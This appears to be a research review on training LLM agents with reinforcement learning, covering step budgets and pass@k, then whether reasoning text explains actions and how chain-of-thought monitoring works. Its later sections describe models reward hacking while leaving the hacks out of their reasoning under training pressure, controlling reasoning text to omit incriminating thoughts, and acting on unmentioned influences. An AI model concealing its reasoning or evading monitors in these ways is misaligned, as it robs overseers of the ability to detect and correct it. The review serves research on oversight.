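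Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece or corrects a condition given earlier. The models tended to stick to their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound. GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to earlier responses. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. This removed many cases in which the model would have made a mistake in the final step anyway.

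Their experiments also show that reinforcement learning can reduce the problem. When the user corrected the conditions of a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 66.9% of the time before training and 83.6% after ordinary GRPO. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for answers to which the original model would assign high probability if it had received all the information at once. This raised the average over three kinds of conversation from 65.9% to 67.6%, a small gain compared with the gain from GRPO alone.

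An agent often has to notice from an error message that its plan has failed, whereas in a conversation the user supplies the correction. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents and found that, in identical states, a model imitated its earlier responses more strongly when its context was longer. They used this finding to train the model without any reward from the environment, teaching it to prefer the action it would write with a shorter history. They report better performance across eight agent environments.

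### What happens when steps are scarce

Correcting an error takes extra steps, so an agent that relies on recovery needs enough of them. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues used a metric introduced by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ steps. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts with that step limit succeeded, the estimate for one task is

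$$\text{Pass@}(K,T)=1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

For example, if 2 out of 64 attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of success is 3.1% for a single attempt and 23.6% for at least one of eight. Raising $K$ lets the agent start over more times, while raising $T$ gives it more time to react to what it finds.

The table shows results for the 4B model with eight attempts per task. The full budget is 70 steps in Frozen Lake, 10 in programming and database queries, and 24 in BFCL. BudgetMix is a variant of the training, described below.

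| Task and budget | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Frozen Lake, full | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Programming, quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Programming, full | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL, full | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries, quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
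| Database queries, full | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With a quarter of the steps, ordinary training gave no advantage on any task. The largest loss was in the 8B model's success rate in programming, which fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. With half the steps, the trained model was already 2 to 6 points ahead of the untrained model.

Some Frozen Lake maps can't be solved in so few steps, but Zhu and colleagues used the shortest paths to compute the best possible result, and both models were well below it. In programming and database work, any task could be solved with a perfect first submission, so the short budget doesn't make any task impossible. The trained model was worse than the untrained one at getting the program right in its first few submissions.

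The prompt stated how many steps the agent had in total and how many remained. In ordinary training the total was always the full budget, so the model had never been trained with a smaller one. PPO and GiGPO, which assign credit to individual steps, avoided the drop in Frozen Lake but not in programming.

During training, BudgetMix randomly picks one of ten limits for each task, from 10% to 100% of the full budget, and applies it to every attempt in the group. In Frozen Lake, the limits are 7, 14 and so on up to 70 steps. An unfinished attempt gets no reward. A detour that makes no difference with a limit of 70 steps can therefore cause failure with a limit of 14, so the same reward now favors efficient moves. In the matched-state test, the BudgetMix model chose better than the untrained one at ordinary states as well.

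BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget and by about 1 point at the full budget, averaged over both model sizes, all four tasks and three training algorithms. It only requires changing a number in the prompt and the program, so anyone who doesn't know in advance how many steps an agent will get has good reason to use it.

### Starting short and adding steps

The step limit also affects whether training stays stable. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models in five kinds of environment, including websites, text games and search. The search agent improved quickly when the limit was ten steps from the start of training, but its performance then collapsed, with redundant reasoning and unproductive actions. Training was stable with a limit of five steps, but performance levelled off.

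*AgentGym-RL* therefore raised the step limit in stages. In search, success rose from 34.0% with ordinary training to 38.25%, or 17 more questions out of 400. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it rose from 22% to 26%, only two more tasks out of 50. A later version of the paper gives stronger support for the search result. It tested seven schedules, such as 5, 8 and then 10 steps, and all scored between 36.8% and 39.1%.

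Staged training is meant to produce a stable agent that can handle long attempts, and it ends with the longest limit, whereas BudgetMix keeps short attempts in the mix until the end. Xi and colleagues nevertheless report that their agent stayed well ahead of untrained models as they varied the limit during testing. Early practice with short attempts may have had a lasting effect, but they didn't test this separately.

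The printed attempts include examples of both recovery and wasted actions. An untrained web agent keeps clicking something that doesn't work, while the trained one gets out of the dead end and finishes the task. In another attempt, the trained agent reaches the right page but then clicks, hovers and scrolls to no purpose.

### Small differences over many steps

An agent can succeed at a multi-step task much more often without a large change at any one step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.8 succeeds with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If the probability per step rises to 0.95, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time.

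This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use it as an illustration, then show that accuracy does not stay constant. Zhu and colleagues' results also contradict the assumption about correction. If the agent still makes a mistake at one step in five but repairs three quarters of its mistakes, only one step in 20 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the chance of success is again about 36%, even though the agent's first choices are no better. The repairs take extra steps, so a tight limit on steps can erase the gain.

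Zhu and colleagues looked for this kind of accumulation in the models' probabilities. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through a command line, they computed the probability that the untrained model assigned to each action. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions. A typical action by the trained model was therefore about one seventh as probable as one by the untrained model, which the researchers consider close enough to call the trained model's actions locally plausible.

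They then compared the log-probability each model assigned to the complete text of successful attempts. For the trained model's attempts, it was about 228 higher under the trained model than under the untrained one. For the untrained model's attempts, it was also higher under the trained model, but by only 26. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the untrained model could plausibly produce each action but would very rarely produce the whole sequence.

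However, the figures for single actions leave out the reasoning, while those for whole attempts include it. Reasoning usually makes up most of an agent's tokens, so much of the large difference for whole attempts could come from how the model reasons rather than from many small changes to its actions. Comparing attempts of similar length still left a difference of 186, but this controls only for the amount of text.

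Zhai, Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model's perplexity on the trained search agent's successful attempts, separating the search queries from the reasoning and answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. It was 2.07 for the queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers. They infer that training mainly changed how the agent combined what it found. But reasoning is usually less predictable than a query built from the words of a question, so some of that gap would probably exist without training.

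### New ability or more frequent success

If an untrained model solves a task once in a hundred attempts and a trained one solves it every time, training may have only improved reliability. Researchers test this by giving both models $K$ attempts at each task. In mathematics, earlier studies found that the untrained model catches up when $K$ is large, which suggests that reinforcement learning only makes the model produce solutions it could already find more often.

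Zhai, Shao and colleagues argue that agents are different when one step depends on the result of another. For example, an agent must find out who directed a film before it can search for the director's nationality. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions, then gave the trained and untrained models 64 attempts at each of 100 such two-part questions. The trained model solved 81 and the untrained model solved 77. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

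The gap at 64 attempts is weak evidence for new ability. Only the trained model solved five of the questions and only the untrained model solved one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A model that solves a question in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64. The researchers define new ability as solving something the untrained model can't solve in any number of attempts, but no finite test can establish this because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. They themselves say that training reweights strategies the model already had.

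The evidence is firmer for a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions, of which the fine-tuned model solved 73. Nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement learning model and one only by the fine-tuned model. Over 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the reinforcement learning model.

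Zhu and colleagues found a more consistent advantage, with their trained models ahead at every number of attempts up to 128. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that post-trained models usually did better on one attempt, but pretrained ones often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The paper compared 14 pairs of openly available models on three agent benchmarks. Each pair had one model straight from pretraining and one that had been through its developer's full post-training.

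On WebShop, post-training raised the share of tasks that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved in all 128 attempts from 0 to 26%, but lowered the share it solved at least once from 88% to 56%. These results can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the pretrained models had a special prompt and more forgiving rules for reading their actions, and the developers' training recipes are only partly public.

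Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on two games, following the RAGEN setup. The table gives averages over five runs. In the adaptive versions, the program raises the sampling temperature during training for tasks the model keeps failing and lowers it for tasks it has mastered.

| Training | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | Frozen Lake, 1 attempt | Frozen Lake, 128 attempts |
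|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adaptive | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO, adaptive | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

This conflicts directly with Zhu and colleagues' result on Frozen Lake. The models and the length of the game differ. RAGEN's attempts are short, so an unskilled model whose attempts vary has a fair chance of finding the solution by luck. Zhu and colleagues' games run up to 70 steps, so a lucky success is less likely and recovering from mistakes matters more. The sampling settings may also contribute, because Zhu and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which limits the variety of the attempts. Oh and colleagues found that a higher temperature improves results over many attempts, so a less restrictive setting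 might have helped Zhu and colleagues' untrained models catch up.

Neither result shows that training taught an agent something it could never have done before. In the 20-step example, the agent with a 1% chance of success would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. But someone who asks an agent to make a payment or book a flight can't let it try 128 times, so an increase from 1% to 36% is as useful to them as a new ability.

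The tasks that a trained model no longer solves matter more for further training, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a task when every attempt gets zero reward. The adaptive temperature partly reversed the decline in the number of tasks solved over 128 attempts in all four comparisons, but the untrained model still solved the most in each.

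## Whether the trained reasoning text explains the action

People who supervise an agent want to learn from its rationale why it acted as it did. Three properties determine whether they can. A rationale is correct if its statements about the situation are true. The action depends on the rationale if a different rationale would have led to a different action. The rationale is revealing if a reader can learn from it what caused the action. Researchers usually call this last property faithfulness, though some also use the word for dependence.

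Each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a kettle under $40, and the shop has two, kettle A at $30 and kettle B at $35.

In one attempt, the agent misreads A's price as $50, writes that only B is within the limit, and buys B. The rationale is wrong, but a reader can see from it exactly why the agent chose B. If the agent had written the right price, it would have bought A.

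In another attempt, the agent writes that A is cheaper and buys it. The statement is true, and the price was the real reason for the purchase. But the prices in the prompt had already determined the choice, so the agent would have bought A whatever rationale it wrote.

In a third attempt, the agent writes the same true sentence, and this time the purchase depends on it. However, the agent wrote in A's favor because the shop had marked A as "sponsored", and nothing in the rationale indicates this. If the label had been on B, the agent would have written that B is within the limit and bought B.

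All three purchases meet the request and earn the full reward, so rewarding the outcome can reinforce all three rationales, including the false one.

### Testing whether the action depends on the text

To test whether an action depends on the reasoning text, researchers keep the prompt fixed, change the reasoning and make the model name an action without reasoning further. They can edit a single statement, cut the text short or replace it with reasoning from another decision. If the action changes, it may have depended on what they changed.

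The action may also have changed because the altered text is unusual for the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested policies trained by reinforcement learning to decide whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, which suggests that the decisions depended strongly on the reasoning. But replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with the full text than the filler did. The content therefore mattered, but the simple cut had exaggerated its effect, which varied in size between training runs.

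Okcu and colleagues included a control of this kind in their grid-world experiments with gpt-oss-20b. A sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its action. A neutral sentence in the same place did so only 9.6% of the time, so most of the effect came from the first sentence's meaning.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a file-moving agent on pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers swapped the two texts. The agent's action followed the reasoning. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the action changed in at most two pairs. Editing just the explicit statements about the lock changed the action in only one pair, presumably because the rest of the text still supported the original decision.

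In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision, so the agent had to work out whether the file was currently locked. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs.

### How training changes this dependence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, examined how an action's dependence on the rationale changes during training. They trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, simulated science experiments and function calls, using either supervised fine-tuning or 200 updates of GRPO. They compared the action a model took after writing a rationale with the action it took when the program opened the action tag before it could write one.

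During supervised fine-tuning, actions taken with and without a rationale improved at about the same rate. The rationale still helped, but no more at the end than at the start. The model could therefore use much of what it learned from examples of reasoning without generating a rationale.

The researchers then replaced each rationale with a random one that supported a different action. As training went on, the models more often took the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. The trend was similar under reinforcement learning.

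Part of this may be good judgment, since a competent agent should ignore a random rationale about a mug when the task is about an egg. The files experiment used reasoning that the same model had written for a nearly identical history, and such reasoning is much harder to dismiss. Household tasks also often require little reasoning, since an agent holding an egg in front of an open microwave can tell the next action from the prompt.

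Liu, Wang and colleagues blame the length of agent prompts. When the model wrote an action, nearly 80% of its attention fell on the prompt, so they argue that training on action tokens mainly strengthens the prompt's direct influence on the action. To weaken that influence, they left the action tokens out of the loss for a random 30% of training samples. The method of He and colleagues instead gives the reasoning tokens less weight. The table shows scores on kinds of task held out of training, averaged over three GRPO runs.

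| Task | 4B, ordinary GRPO | 4B, some actions left out | 8B, ordinary GRPO | 8B, some actions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Science experiments | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Function calls | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Scores rose in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.3 points out of 100, and by about 2 points on familiar kinds of task. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because leaving out part of the training signal can also reduce overfitting in general.

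After training on outcomes, a model's actions can still depend on its reasoning text. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to pick the better of two proposed actions, with no reward for the reasoning itself. They report that interventions on the reasoning showed that it causally affected the choice.

### Influences that the text leaves out

The third kettle purchase would pass every test so far, because changing the rationale would change the purchase. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this formally. For a monitor to learn anything from the rationale, the mutual information between the rationale and the output has to be above zero, but that isn't enough. The monitor may be unable to extract the information that is there. (Template collapse concerns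 a different quantity, the mutual information between the rationale and the *situation*.)

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied hidden influences of this kind in *Thought Branches*. Because a model could have written many different rationales, they removed parts of one and had the model rewrite the rest many times. This also shows whether the model puts a deleted idea back in later, which a single edit would miss. They gave models hints that affected the answer but that the models never mentioned. The hints shifted the reasoning slightly at many points, and the effect persisted after the researchers removed the hints because the text already written carried it forward. The "sponsored" label could work the same way, leaving no single sentence that a reader could identify as the problem.

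### OpenAI's study of monitorability

Usually nobody can observe what drove an action, so developers often ask instead whether someone reading the reasoning text could catch misbehavior. They call this monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it by giving a second model the reasoning and multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

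Wang, Low and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used two indirect measures to find out which parts of a model's development make monitoring harder (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

The first measure is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. If it can work out a harmful plan that way, there is no reasoning for a monitor to read. The second is controllability, or how well a model can make its reasoning text follow instructions, such as solving a problem without using a certain word. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text.

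The two measures depended on different parts of model development. The ability to reason without writing closely tracked how well a model predicted text right after pretraining, as measured by perplexity. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning could make models better at controlling their reasoning text, as could training on text generated by other models. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

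Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't avoid the problem. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that all leading developers should publish the relationship for their own models. The evidence is a correlation, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity. The link is still plausible, because a model that predicts text better has presumably learned to do more computation before each token.

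The finding on reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was low in leading models, rose with model size and fell quickly with more post-training, a stage that usually includes reinforcement learning. Wang, Low and colleagues write only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, so the direction of the effect may depend on what the training rewards. Neither measure shows what a model does by default. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can leave out a word when told to may never do so on its own.

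### Rewarding the outcome and rewarding the text

Most of the agents in earlier sections earned reward only for what they did. A designer can also reward or penalize the reasoning text for what it contains. In the VAGEN study, for example, agents earned extra reward for describing the scene correctly. But an accurate description of the shop's page could still omit the effect of the "sponsored" label.

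Penalties for unwanted thoughts carry a greater risk, because a model can learn to stop writing such thoughts while continuing the behavior.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the change.

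Small amounts of training pressure on reasoning text may do little harm. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning.

Rewarding only the output is safer, but it can still change the reasoning text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so the reward reinforces that reasoning.

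Rewarding the text can also improve it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, measured by the mutual information between the two. This reward needs no monitor, so the model has none to learn to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But the reward strengthens the link between text and output, which the third kettle purchase already had. It is unclear whether the method also makes models mention influences they would otherwise leave out.

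### How far to rely on written reasoning

The argument for reading rationales is that language models need the text to carry out long calculations. A transformer, the usual type of language model, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and use them when producing later tokens. Korbak, in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, describes this as a fortunate feature of current models because it forces them to put their reasoning into readable language. On this view, a harder task requires the model to write out more of its reasoning.

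The experiments with locked files support this, since the agent's action followed its reasoning even when the agent had to infer a changed state. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not materially reduce monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this kind of monitoring imperfect and fragile but still worth using.

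Those who think the reasoning text is too unreliable to depend on can point to cases where models used hints or hacked rewards without mentioning it. They also argue that fewer and fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on problems it had to answer without writing any reasoning. It estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though this is uncertain because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had earlier predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

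The two positions are compatible as long as the claim for written reasoning is limited to tasks the model can't do without it. The newer evidence mainly shows that what models can do without written reasoning is changing quickly. A long task also consists of many short decisions. An agent may need pages of text to plan a week of purchases, but it can decide to favor a sponsored kettle, or send a payment to the wrong account, in a single step without written reasoning.

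A monitor can still learn a good deal from what an agent does write. If a shopping agent writes that it is choosing a kettle because the shop sponsors it, the user has good reason to check the purchase. A rationale containing only sensible remarks about the price is much weaker evidence that the sponsorship label had no effect.
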